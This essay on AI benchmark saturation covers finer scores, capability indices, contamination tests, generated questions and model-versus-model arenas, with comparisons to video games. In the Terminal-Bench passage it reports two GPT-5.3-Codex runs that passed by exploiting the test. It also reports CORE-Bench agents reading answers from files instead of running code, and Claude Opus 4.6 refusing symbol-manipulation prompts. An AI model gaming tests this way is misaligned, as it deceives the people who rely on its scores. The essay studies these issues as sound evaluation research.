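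The limit stops one task from dominating the average. In SWE-fficiency, a test of speeding up existing code, the expert made one program only 1.001 times as fast. Without a limit, that task alone would account for a third of the total score. But agents can saturate this score too, if they keep reaching three. Dong and colleagues would then replace the reference with a stronger one.

Diablo III's leaderboard did much the same when it ranked players who had cleared the highest Greater Rift level by their times.

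### Where finer scores help

The results for four of the benchmarks are below. The saturation index is a variant of Akhtar and colleagues' index, so lower values mean clearer separation.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers in the top ten: pass/fail, then finer score | Saturation index: pass/fail, then finer score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1, 3 | 1.00, 0.03 |
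| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2, 3 | 0.63, 0.58 |
| SWE-fficiency (seven models) | 36.3% | 4, 4 | 0.10, 0.02 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4, 3 | 0.10, 0.73 |

Only ALE-Bench improved greatly. Pass/fail scoring already worked well on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, and the finer score worked less well there because a few extreme results added noise. On AlgoTune, where agents speed up numerical programs, most runs beat the reference, but the top five were still hard to separate. Leaving room for scores above the reference seems to help mainly when pass/fail scoring has failed, and even then it may not help much.

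Dong and colleagues also ran a small experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. One of its tasks is to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query, checks that it is fast enough and discards the time. Eighteen of the benchmark's 89 tasks discard a quantity this way. They changed 13 of these tasks to print the quantity, then ran four models three times on each, for about $115 in total.

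Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on passes. On a task about investment portfolios, all their runs passed, but Opus's median speed-up was 10.9-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for the other two. On a task about recovering a neural network, their median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60, a factor of nearly 40.

These gaps are striking, but each comes from one task and three attempts per model. Across all 13 tasks, the finer scores separated four of the six pairs of models, one more than pass/fail did, and that extra difference disappeared when only passing runs were counted. The printed quantities also helped catch cheating. Two runs by a fourth model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had passed by exploiting the test, and both had unusual values.

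Many tasks have no such quantity to recover. Dong and colleagues found none in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from a computer-use benchmark and 20 from a customer-service one. A bug fix usually either works or doesn't. An evaluator could ask for the fastest possible code instead, but that would test a different skill.

### What else a saturated test can measure

Even when every answer is either right or wrong, agents can differ in how they reach it and how much that costs. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied this with CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. After the best agents approached 100%, the researchers reviewed records of what agents had done.

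The researchers found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. In some cases, an agent could read the answer in a file that came with the paper instead of running the code. Earlier agents had rarely got far enough for these problems to show. They repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added new ones, which left 39 tasks. The best agent still scored 100%, and several others scored 97.4%, so the shortcuts had not caused the saturation. The corrected test was more trustworthy but no better at separating the leading agents.

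The agents also scored highly on a new set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, and two of them scored 100%. With so few tasks, though, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 83%.

Cost separated the leaders better. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both scored 97.4% on the corrected test, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly 60% less.

The scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work, also made a large difference. GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold but only 51.3% with another, CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6, however, scored 100% with CORE-Agent. A leaderboard that credits such scores to the model alone could be badly misleading. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

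To measure reliability, Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence predicted which answers were right no better than chance. Accuracy scores had not shown this weakness at all. Consistency between runs added less information, because the more accurate agents were also more consistent. This is almost unavoidable when accuracy is close to 100%, so consistency saturates along with accuracy. If an agent passes 97% of its runs, two runs of the same task can disagree at most about 6% of the time.

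### An experiment on helping people

A high score doesn't show that an agent is useful to someone doing the same work. Nadgir and colleagues ran a randomised experiment to test whether an agent helps. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each attempted ten papers, five with an agent and five without. The 50 sessions were limited to three hours each.

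Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. Five of the 25 unaided sessions reached the time limit and none of the aided ones did, so the true difference was probably larger. In 19 of the aided sessions, the agent did all the work after a person had started it.

The participants were study authors and knew when they had help, which could have affected how they worked. They also had no independently verified answers to check against, so the experiment measured speed but not correctness. The result is decent evidence that such agents save time on this kind of work. But the experiment used only one agent, GPT-5.4 with Codex CLI, so it can't show which of two leading agents saves more time. Detecting a small difference would take a much larger experiment.

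### Breadth in games and in evaluation

Scoring an old test on more measures is like adding breadth to a game instead of raising its level cap. An agent can cost less to run or judge its own confidence better without becoming more accurate, so these measures are like the gliders in Guild Wars 2. Consistency mostly rises with accuracy, so it is closer to EverQuest's permanent bonuses.

Using more measures also makes comparisons harder to summarise. If one agent is cheaper and another is more accurate about its own limits, someone has to decide which matters more. Dong and colleagues combined quality and cost into one score on ALE-Bench. Changing the weight on cost from 0.5 to 2 reversed the order of 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs of models, so they recommend reporting quality and cost separately.

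### Joining many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead combines many tests into one number. It is Epoch AI's continuing version of the common scale that Ho and colleagues built, and it uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The argument for the index is that single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, while people want to compare models over longer periods.

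Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the two-parameter formula from item response theory to give a model's expected score on a whole benchmark instead of its chance of answering one item, and replaces the item's discrimination with the benchmark's slope. Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a new one 150, both with a slope of 0.1. A model at 140 should score 73% on the old one and 27% on the new one. Scores from models that took both tests show how far apart the benchmarks are in difficulty. A model at 115 that took only the old test (18%) can then be placed on the same scale as a model at 165 that took only the new one (82%).

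Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. The slopes vary a lot. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of about 145. But a model's capability needs to rise by only 13 points for its score to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with 35 points on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI should saturate sooner.

Epoch AI arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that Epoch AI changed its statistical method in 2026 so that its uncertainty estimates are better justified.

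Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof". This is true in the sense that comparisons between older models still hold when the tests they took become useless for newer ones. But the index still needs hard tests to measure the newest models. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored 98% on everything would have no ECI until someone added harder benchmarks.

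Reducing all test results to one capability is also a strong simplification. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty suits both. It estimates four abilities instead, but loses the simple ranking that makes the ECI attractive.

### An index whose contents keep changing

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on current benchmarks that it has to keep replacing. In September 2026, it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because models had saturated it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company had held back updates to keep the index stable, but decided that the best models were improving too quickly to wait for the next full version.

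Version 5 followed in October. None of its nine tests had been in January's version in the same form, according to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Four of the nine were already in the previous version, so the tests were replaced gradually over ten months, which is closer to a card game's rotation than to a wipe.

Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable. In July, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Plotting both scores on one chart would make the best AI appear to have become slightly worse.

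The lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also widened from 3 points to 12 between versions. One possible reason is that more of the new index uses private questions or answers, which would remove any advantage from contamination. The new tests may also demand skills that open-weight models lack, or they may spread all the models further apart. The index numbers alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

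One replacement, HLE-Diamond, shows that a revision can change more than a test's difficulty. It has 1,000 refined questions from Humanity's Last Exam, of which 272 include images. Artificial Analysis had previously used only the text questions. A model that can't process images now gets the text alone and still has to answer, so it may lose points for a reason that didn't affect the old scores. However, the new version usefully separates 500 reasoning questions from 500 knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but 58% and 50% respectively on knowledge.

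### Dropping the questions that everyone solves

CritPt is a set of 70 research-level physics questions. When its makers released a corrected version, seven leading models solved 30 of the questions in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis left those 30 out of the index and kept the other 40. GPT-6 Astra led with 72% on the reduced set, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%.

If both models would always solve the 30 missing questions, their scores on the full set would be 84% and about 78%. Dropping the questions widens the gap from about 6 points to 11, but it also increases the random error by the same factor, 1.75. Like a squish in reverse, this makes the numbers bigger without adding information about which model is better. It does affect the overall index, where the gap now contributes 1.1 points instead of 0.6.

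The selection also introduces a small bias. Suppose each of the seven models has a 98% chance of solving a question. The chance that all 35 attempts succeed is 49%, so about half of such questions stay in the reduced set because at least one attempt fails by chance. If the same attempts are used to score the seven models, they will appear slightly weaker than a new model of equal ability. For a similar reason, Artificial Analysis discourages direct comparisons between the models used to filter the original Humanity's Last Exam and other models.

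The easy questions could still help separate weaker models. Artificial Analysis still runs all 70, so it can report the full results separately.

### Why Artificial Analysis added a second index

Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index, which it describes as a single scale that stays consistent over time, so that people can compare models released years apart. Like the ECI, it uses item response theory. People can follow the trend on the Progress Index, which leaves the company free to keep changing the Intelligence Index to suit those choosing a model now.

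The website Globaia, which had used the Intelligence Index to chart progress since 2023, switched to the ECI in November 2026 because version 5 of the Intelligence Index had re-scored only the newest models. But Epoch AI recalculates the whole ECI as data arrive, so earlier scores can still move by a few points.

Unlike a squish, both scales combine results from several tests, which can separate models that tie on one test. But as with a squish, the designers are free to choose the numbers, and that matters when people use the scales to measure speed.

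### What linking error does to claims about speed

A scale can put every model in the right order and still give the wrong rate of progress. The most direct evidence is in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu built a quality scale from 4,605 benchmark scores and used it to estimate how fast the price of AI was falling at constant quality. The main estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points, or about half, each year. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it changed the distances between them enough to move the estimate by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of its original size.

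Blizzard's second squish did the same to gear from old expansions, so using item levels to measure how fast power had grown would have given a very different answer after the patch.

Linking errors can produce false accelerations in two ways. Suppose models really improve by ten points a year, and researchers add new tests to the scale. If the link places the new tests three points too high, that year's gain looks like 13 points, a 30% acceleration, and the next year's gain returns to ten. If the link instead overstates each unit of ability on the new tests by 20%, every later year shows a gain of 12 points. The second error is harder to notice because it looks like a lasting change.

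The usual protection is to run the same models on both sets of tests, which may not take much work. Dong and colleagues linked an older and a harder half of ALE-Bench by re-running only three reference agents, and came within one to three points of the accuracy that re-running every old model would have given. That is good enough to compare models whose scores are far apart, but an error of a few points could still matter to a claim that progress has sped up by a third.

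Even a perfect link doesn't settle what counts as steady progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that progress looks like a gentle straight line on the ECI and a steep exponential in METR's time horizons. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all previous progress combined when measured in hours, but a little more than one doubling on a logarithmic scale. Neither unit is obviously the natural one, so a claim of acceleration means little without a stated scale and a comparison of the new rate with the earlier trend on that scale.

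A shortage of hard questions can also hide an acceleration. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* found almost straight trends and no sign of a change in pace, but its test had no questions above the fifth level of difficulty. This weakened its estimates for the strongest models, where a recent acceleration would show up. Ho and colleagues think their method can detect sudden accelerations, but caution that real ones may be more gradual.

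Some comparisons avoid the problem of units. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that the best proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change that figure, as long as the models stayed in the same order. But the figure can't show whether progress is speeding up, since the lag could stay at 93 days whether progress was fast or slow.

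## Experiments: refreshed and machine-written test questions

Re-scoring an old test only draws more information from its existing questions. Some benchmarks regularly add new questions, much as Path of Exile starts new leagues, and others use a program or an AI model to write them. Researchers can study these remedies with controls that game studios rarely had, because they can give the same model both an old question and a new one of similar difficulty.

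### Benchmarks with dated questions

A model can't have memorised the answer to a question written after its training data ended. Three well-known benchmarks rely on this.

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) takes questions on mathematics, coding, language and other subjects from recent sources and scores the answers automatically against known correct ones. According to UK Government BEIS's *LiveBench* page, the questions turn over completely every six months, and the team waits before publishing the newest ones.

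LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses problems from programming contests. According to systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench*, each problem comes with the date of its contest, so an evaluator can limit the test to problems newer than a model's training data.

SWE-rebench, from the AI company Nebius, tests how well AI models repair software. Its tasks are real problem reports from the code-sharing site GitHub, paired with the changes that fixed them. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a fully automatic pipeline that collects these pairs, sets up the software each one needs and checks that its tests work. It had produced more than 21,000 tasks by then. The leaderboard uses a smaller selection of 860 tasks as of June 2026 (Andriushchenko 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*).

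| Benchmark | Source of questions | How it stays fresh | Old questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench | Recent publications and datasets | Full turnover every six months | Leave the test |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | Evaluators choose problems by date | Stay, with their dates |
| SWE-rebench | GitHub problem reports and fixes | New batches of tasks | Stay, sorted by month |

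All the questions behind a year-old LiveBench score have since been replaced, so comparing it with a new score requires running the old model again. The other two benchmarks keep their old questions, which makes comparisons easier as long as the testing conditions stay the same. SWE-rebench changed its conditions in February 2026, replacing a limit of 80 steps per task with a limit of 128,000 tokens on how much text a model could have in view at once.

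Dating the questions also helps only while someone keeps adding new ones. LiveCodeBench's sixth release ended with contests from April 2025, so it has no clean problems for a model trained on later data. SWE-rebench has a clearer record of updates in 2026. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that the maintainers added 110 tasks in a spring update and have moved from small monthly batches to larger ones.

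### Why models spread out on a fresh test

AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reports that the top six coding models were 1.3 points apart on SWE-bench Verified but nearly six points apart on SWE-rebench's new tasks. It treats the wider gap as a sign that some models owed their old scores to contamination.

Saturation could explain the difference just as well. OpenAI's audit suggested that the real ceiling of SWE-bench Verified was near 84%. If so, models scoring 80% and 78.7% were solving 95.2% and 93.7% of the tasks that could fairly be solved. By the item response theory formula, the same difference in ability would produce a gap of about seven points on a test where the models solve half the tasks. The six-point spread can therefore be explained without cheating or leaked answers.

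Luck could also account for some of it. Even with 110 tasks, the score of a model that solves about half of them has a standard error of nearly five percentage points.

An individual model's score can fall much further. DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 21.3% on SWE-rebench, according to Paper Notes' *SWE-rebench*, which attributes the gap to contamination. But SWE-rebench's tasks may instead be harder.

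An older model that predates both sets can help separate the effect of harder questions from that of contamination. If a newer model falls from 70% on the old set to 50% on the new one, while the older model falls from 55% to 45%, the new set is roughly ten points harder, and contamination is a likely explanation for the other ten points of the newer model's fall.

Without such a control, a date split can be hard to interpret. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) divided 1,000 data-science tasks by whether the source question appeared before or after June 2024. Pass rates were on average 3.5% lower on the newer tasks. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.6% to 60.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 59.3% to 63.5%. Only 96 tasks were newer, so changes of this size could easily be due to chance. The models, which came out in 2026 or shortly before, had probably also trained on data from well after June 2024, so even the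 newer questions may have been in their training data. *DSEffi-Bench* uses the split only as a sensitivity check.

### GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic

A cleaner method is to write new questions that match old ones. The best-known examples start from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

In 2024 the data company Scale AI commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,000 new problems. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), GSM1k's makers matched it to GSM8K on how many people could solve the problems, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several model families had consistent gaps across model sizes. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps (rank correlation 0.6). The strongest models of the time showed little or no gap.

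That correlation makes memorisation a plausible cause, but not the only one. *Excess Separability* notes that GSM1k could be harder in some way the matching missed, or that models might have adapted to GSM8K's style without memorising particular questions.

For GSM-Symbolic, researchers at Apple turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with slots for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 questions that required the same reasoning as the originals. Scores fell consistently across the 25 models they tested, and they concluded that the models' reasoning was much weaker than their GSM8K scores suggested. In another version, they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. One such clause cut accuracy by up to 65%, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026).

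The result for names and numbers has not held up well. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-ran 20 of the original models and found a statistically significant fall in only eight. They allowed each template to have its own difficulty, because a model that struggles with one version of a problem will probably struggle with the other 49. Even if no model had been affected, 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce one false positive on average.

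Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions tended to have larger numbers than the originals. When they took this into account, the fall was no longer significant for four of the eight models. One small model, phi-2, did equally well on old and new questions when it could write a program to do the sums, so its problem seems to have been arithmetic. Only two models had results that pointed mainly to patterns learned in training.

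This re-analysis weakens the original claim but doesn't prove that the other models had memorised nothing. A score of 80% on the 100 original questions has a standard error of up to four points, so the test could easily miss a fall of two or three points. All 20 models were fairly small, with under 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and none was recent.

*MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested newer models on GSM-Symbolic, and all of them scored lower than on GSM8K. But larger numbers in the questions would tend to lower every model's score, so a drop across all the models isn't strong evidence of memorisation.

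### Comparisons on newer models

Three studies from 2026 change familiar questions in other ways. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* alters the text of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. *MemoReason* replaces real people and places with fictitious ones in questions that a model can answer from the accompanying text. *ALIAS* renames the parts of 111 software specifications and checks by computer that each specification still behaves the same way. *From Small to Large*, also from 2026, leaves medical exam questions unchanged but separates those a model can reconstruct from those it can't.

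| Comparison | Models | Loss on unfamiliar questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME problems with altered text | GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| AIME problems with altered text | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| AIME problems with altered text | Qwen3-30B, Nemotron-7B | 47%, 53% |
| Fictitious names for real ones | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.4 points |
| New names in unseen specifications | Gemma family, Qwen family | 1.3 points, 4.9 points |
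| Medical questions that a model can't reconstruct | Average of all models | 7.4 points |

The strongest models usually lose a few points, while some smaller ones lose about half their score on altered mathematics problems. One exception is Claude Opus 4.6, which lost 52% on the AIME problems, mostly because it refused to process prompts that involved manipulating symbols. From the score alone, a reader could have mistaken those refusals for memorisation or poor reasoning.

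Near the top of a test, a drop of a few points can mean a large relative increase in errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.67% to 92.30% when the names changed, so its error rate rose by a factor of nearly 1.8, from 4.33% to 7.70%. A small drop is not necessarily a good sign. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.37 points but ranked seventh on the questions with fictitious names.

*ALIAS* has the most useful control. Its figures in the table come from an experiment that exposed open models to some tasks in training but not others. New names lowered scores even on the unseen tasks, where the models had no answers to remember. Unusual names can therefore make a task harder by themselves, and researchers who rename questions without such a control will attribute too much of the fall in scores to memorisation. The size of this effect differed between the two model families, so researchers can't correct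 for it by subtracting a standard amount.

The medical result needs similar caution, because a question that is easy to reconstruct may also be typical or easy to answer. The study found evidence against the idea that larger models do better just because they have memorized more. When only the larger of two models answered a question correctly, it tended to be less familiar with that question than with others.

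Accuracy can fall much further on individual problems. According to *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy on one olympiad-style problem fell from 100% to 60% after someone rephrased it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 60% to 30% on another because of typing errors. These examples show that strong models can be fragile, but not how often this happens, because the organisers chose them.

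For the strongest models, unfamiliar wording seems to lower scores enough to change the order of closely matched leaders. The drop is too small to explain why scores on so many benchmarks have climbed from very low to nearly perfect.

### Fresh questions don't delay mastery

The AIME is close to a natural experiment, because its organisers write 30 new questions every year and try to keep the difficulty about the same. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved about 12% of the 2024 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored about 93% on the 2025 questions without tools, although its training data officially ended in mid-2024, months before the exam.

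o4-mini may have seen similar problems, and the stated end of a model's training data does not always cover every stage of training. Still, an annual supply of new questions did not keep the test difficult. This also fits the failure of Akhtar and colleagues to detect any benefit from private test questions, although they had only four private benchmarks to go on.

The maintainer of a dated benchmark therefore has to replace the questions and make them harder. White and colleagues planned for this from the beginning and promised harder versions of LiveBench's tasks over time. SWE-rebench's maintainers filter tasks for difficulty as well as quality.

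### Generators with a difficulty setting

A program can write new questions more cheaply than people can, and often lets an evaluator choose how hard they are. Reasoning Gym is a free library of more than 100 such programs, covering subjects including algebra, logic, puzzles and games. The user sets parameters such as grid size or number length, and the program generates a problem and can mark the answer.

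One of these generators makes GSM-Symbolic questions. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) describes how it picks one of a fixed set of templates, fills in new names and numbers, and accepts only an answer that exactly matches the correct one. It can produce an enormous number of questions but, as with Compton's bowls of oatmeal, they are all versions of the same few problems.

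Statistics can show how little the extra bowls add. If n questions come in groups of m from the same template, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, they are worth about this many independent questions:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Adding new templates to GSM-Symbolic would provide far more information than adding new numbers to existing ones. The benchmark has 5,000 questions, with 50 from each template. If the correlation between results on questions from the same template is 0.5, the full set provides about as much information as 196 independent questions. Writing ten times as many questions from each template would raise this only to about 200, while doubling the number of templates, with 50 questions each, would raise it to 392.

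A public generator can also supply unlimited training data. Reasoning Gym is meant for training models as well as testing them. A developer can train a model on millions of generated examples without seeing the exact questions in a later test, and the model may learn a method that works only on the generator's templates. Using a new seed for the test offers little protection against this, because the new questions come from the same templates.

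Whether a higher difficulty setting requires a new ability depends on what the setting changes. A generator called iGSM builds each word problem from a network of arithmetic operations, and the number of operations sets the difficulty. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) used it to test models on problems with 2 to 20 operations. Problems with more operations needed longer written reasoning, but the operations were still grade-school arithmetic. Raising the difficulty this way seems mostly to make the work longer, like giving a monster in Diablo III more health.

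An evaluator can use a short calculation to check whether harder problems only offer more chances to slip. If so, a model that solves 90% of problems with five operations should solve about 66% of those with 20 (0.9⁴). A score of 20% would suggest that long problems pose some extra difficulty, such as keeping track of many quantities at once, while 85% would suggest that the model catches some of its own mistakes. The calculation assumes that slips are independent, so it is only a rough guide.

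Other changes make a question harder without making it much longer. Adding an irrelevant clause tests whether a model can tell which information matters. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* also includes unsolvable versions of problems, which test whether a model notices that there is no solution. Evaluators who want a generator to last should probably look for more changes of this kind, in addition to raising the number of steps.

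### Can AI write the next test?

People still have to think of new templates and new kinds of difficulty. Kinniment and colleagues at METR tested whether models could do some of that work by asking them to design AI evaluations that METR might use in its own research. METR's staff scored the results.

METR staff considered none of the models' evaluation designs useful, according to Newsroom America, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that none was good enough for METR to use. Both quote METR as describing Claude Opus 5.5's performance as "borderline above the bar" and that of models a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". If the bar was lower than METR's standard for adopting a design, Opus 5.5 could have met it without producing an evaluation the staff would use.

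Models still improved substantially over a year, and it would be risky to assume that they will remain this weak. Faisal notes that METR had only a few tasks of this kind, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

Designing an evaluation involves more than writing questions. The designer has to decide which ability matters, find tasks that depend on it, choose a scoring method and work out what a high score would mean. Models have had more success with writing questions, as in Marro and colleagues' mathematics project.

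*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) presents another automatic method, FLAME, which makes questions about machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance from source material. To check for contamination, the researchers hid part of each question, such as one of its answer options, and asked a model to supply it. A model that has memorised the question may be able to supply text that nobody could work out from the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all succeeded much less often on FLAME's questions than on existing benchmarks.

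This is good evidence that the questions were new to the models, but it doesn't show that they were difficult or measured anything important. The researchers also suspect that some of FLAME's questions follow a pattern that helps a model guess the next option.

SWE-rebench avoids part of this problem by automatically collecting tasks from material that people wrote. The tasks have some connection to useful work even if no expert reviews them, but their tests may be wrong, as they were for many tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

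### When the writer and the test-taker make the same mistakes

*The 7-2026 generation*, from a small project called Bench Labs, describes a benchmark with 300 questions at each difficulty level, across 17 categories. Free AI models drafted the questions without knowing what the benchmark was for. A program removed near-duplicates, and a different model answered every question outside mathematics without seeing the intended answer. The project dropped any question whose answer this second model could not defend.

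Checking questions with another model should remove many badly written ones, but it can also remove good ones. Suppose a draft has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, all with correct answers, and the checking model gets 90 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones right. If only those 110 questions are kept, the share of hard questions falls from half to 18%, and the test loses most of the questions that might have separated stronger models.

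Accepting a question with a wrong answer is the worse error, and it will happen whenever the models that write and check the question make the same mistake. Suppose five questions in a test of 100 have wrong answers for this reason. A perfect model would score 95, while a model that made the same five mistakes but answered everything else correctly would score 100. The test would rank the worse model first, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't help.

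Models might also leave out whole types of question. If a model is bad at identifying problems that have no solution, for example, it may never include one in a test. Checking the finished questions would not reveal the gap. People who use models for real work are more likely to notice it, because they see failures that nobody planned to test for.

Using models from several developers should reduce these risks, but the models may have learned the same errors from similar training data. Programs can check answers more independently when those answers are numbers, proofs or working code. In other subjects, some human checking still seems necessary, though experts don't have to review every question. If 5% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, an expert who checks 60 questions at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer.

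## Evaluations in use that have no top score

Fresh questions, longer tasks and finer scores can keep a benchmark useful for longer, but most tests that use them still have a top score of 100%. Several evaluations now in use have either no known maximum or one that the best models are still far from reaching. Some resemble the endless dungeons and matched opponents of online games.

### What a new benchmark has to give up

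Greg Burnham argues for such designs in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). In a classic reasoning benchmark, the tasks use only text, an expert can finish each one within several hours, the answers are easy to grade, and experts do better than models. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was a typical example and lasted about two years. Burnham thinks this combination is now obsolete and that a new benchmark has to give up at least one of the four features.

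A test that uses more than text can still be inexpensive to produce. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA kit, then asked models which step in the manual first used each part. The best models scored about 40%, while people seem able to do the task in well under half an hour. A test with longer tasks could have a model play many games of Magic in a row. If the work is hard to grade, people can judge it, ideally professionals who already do so, such as the editors of a law review. If people no longer need to outperform the models, a test can set tasks that no person knows how to do, or has done as well as possible.

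Some of these changes still leave a top score. A model can get every furniture question right or complete a long task. Human judges can credit work that no answer key anticipated, but only if they can see that it is better. Testing beyond human ability is the most promising of the four changes, because nobody knows the best possible result.

Recent results support this doubt about human grading. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems in mathematics, and 30 experts graded the anonymised solutions. The best system solved nine, and each of the ten was solved by at least one system. But the experts also found differences that a count of correct answers would not show. They judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of the ten from a more elaborate system built on the same model.

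The classic format can still expose weaknesses, too. Burnham has a favourite GSM8K question that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly gets wrong. But such questions are getting harder to find, and a collection of them would mostly show that models can make mistakes.

### Models against each other

In the Kaggle Game Arena, which Google launched in August 2025, models play strategy games against each other, starting with chess. The rules and the software that connects each model to the game are public. Each pair of models plays more than a hundred matches, and the results determine the ranking. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* argues that such a test gets harder as the opponents improve.

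A tournament in which eight models play 100 matches per pair should separate them well. Each model plays 700 matches, so if there are no draws, the standard error of its share of wins is about two percentage points, or roughly 13 Elo points for a model with an even record. The number of matches grows quickly as models are added, from 2,800 for eight models (28 pairs) to 43,500 for 30 models (435 pairs).

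Elo ratings are relative, so tracking progress over time also requires some opponents that never change. Existing chess programs could fill this role. Google says specialised programs such as Stockfish would beat every frontier model. Stockfish also has adjustable strength, so the organisers could enter several weakened copies and keep them the same for years.

A game can also stop showing which player is better once both play well enough. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. The strongest chess programs draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers of computer tournaments make them start from unbalanced ones. Language models are far from playing chess that well, but a simpler game could saturate much sooner.

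The weakest point is the link between game results and performance at other work. Google compares planning in a game to the thinking that people need in science and business, but offers no evidence that a model's chess ranking predicts its performance in either. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham cited the chess computer Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov as a milestone that did not signal that general intelligence was near. A developer could also train a model heavily on chess and raise its ranking without making it better at anything else.

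CodeClash, which Yang, Lieret and colleagues introduced in 2025, is closer to useful work because the models write software that plays for them. In each of a tournament's 15 rounds, the models edit their programs, which then compete at a task such as controlling robots or playing poker. The models can study records of earlier rounds and decide for themselves what to improve.

Eight models competed in 1,680 tournaments. Their code grew messier and more repetitive over the rounds, which would probably not have shown up in a test of single bug fixes. The best models also lost every round against a program written by an expert human. Those models are now old, but the human's program could still serve as a fixed opponent for new ones.

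A single rating can hide which programs beat which in such contests. If A's program usually beats B's, B's usually beats C's and C's usually beats A's, all three may end up with the same rating. Adding several more programs that play like C's would then lower A's rating and raise B's, although neither program had changed.

Call of Duty has enough players to match most people with an opponent of similar skill, but only a few models are near the frontier at any time. If one model is much better than the rest, its wins show that it is the best but not by how much.

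### Letting users vote

Human-voted arenas decide winners by people's preferences rather than by the rules of a game. On LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena in 2023, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A formula much like Elo's turns the votes into ratings. Users keep supplying new requests, and the ratings have no maximum.

Google says this kind of test solves memorisation and saturation, but objects that human preferences are subjective. Users may prefer a longer or more attractively formatted answer to a more accurate one. LMArena has added a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, but the adjustment can't correct for users who don't know which answer is right.

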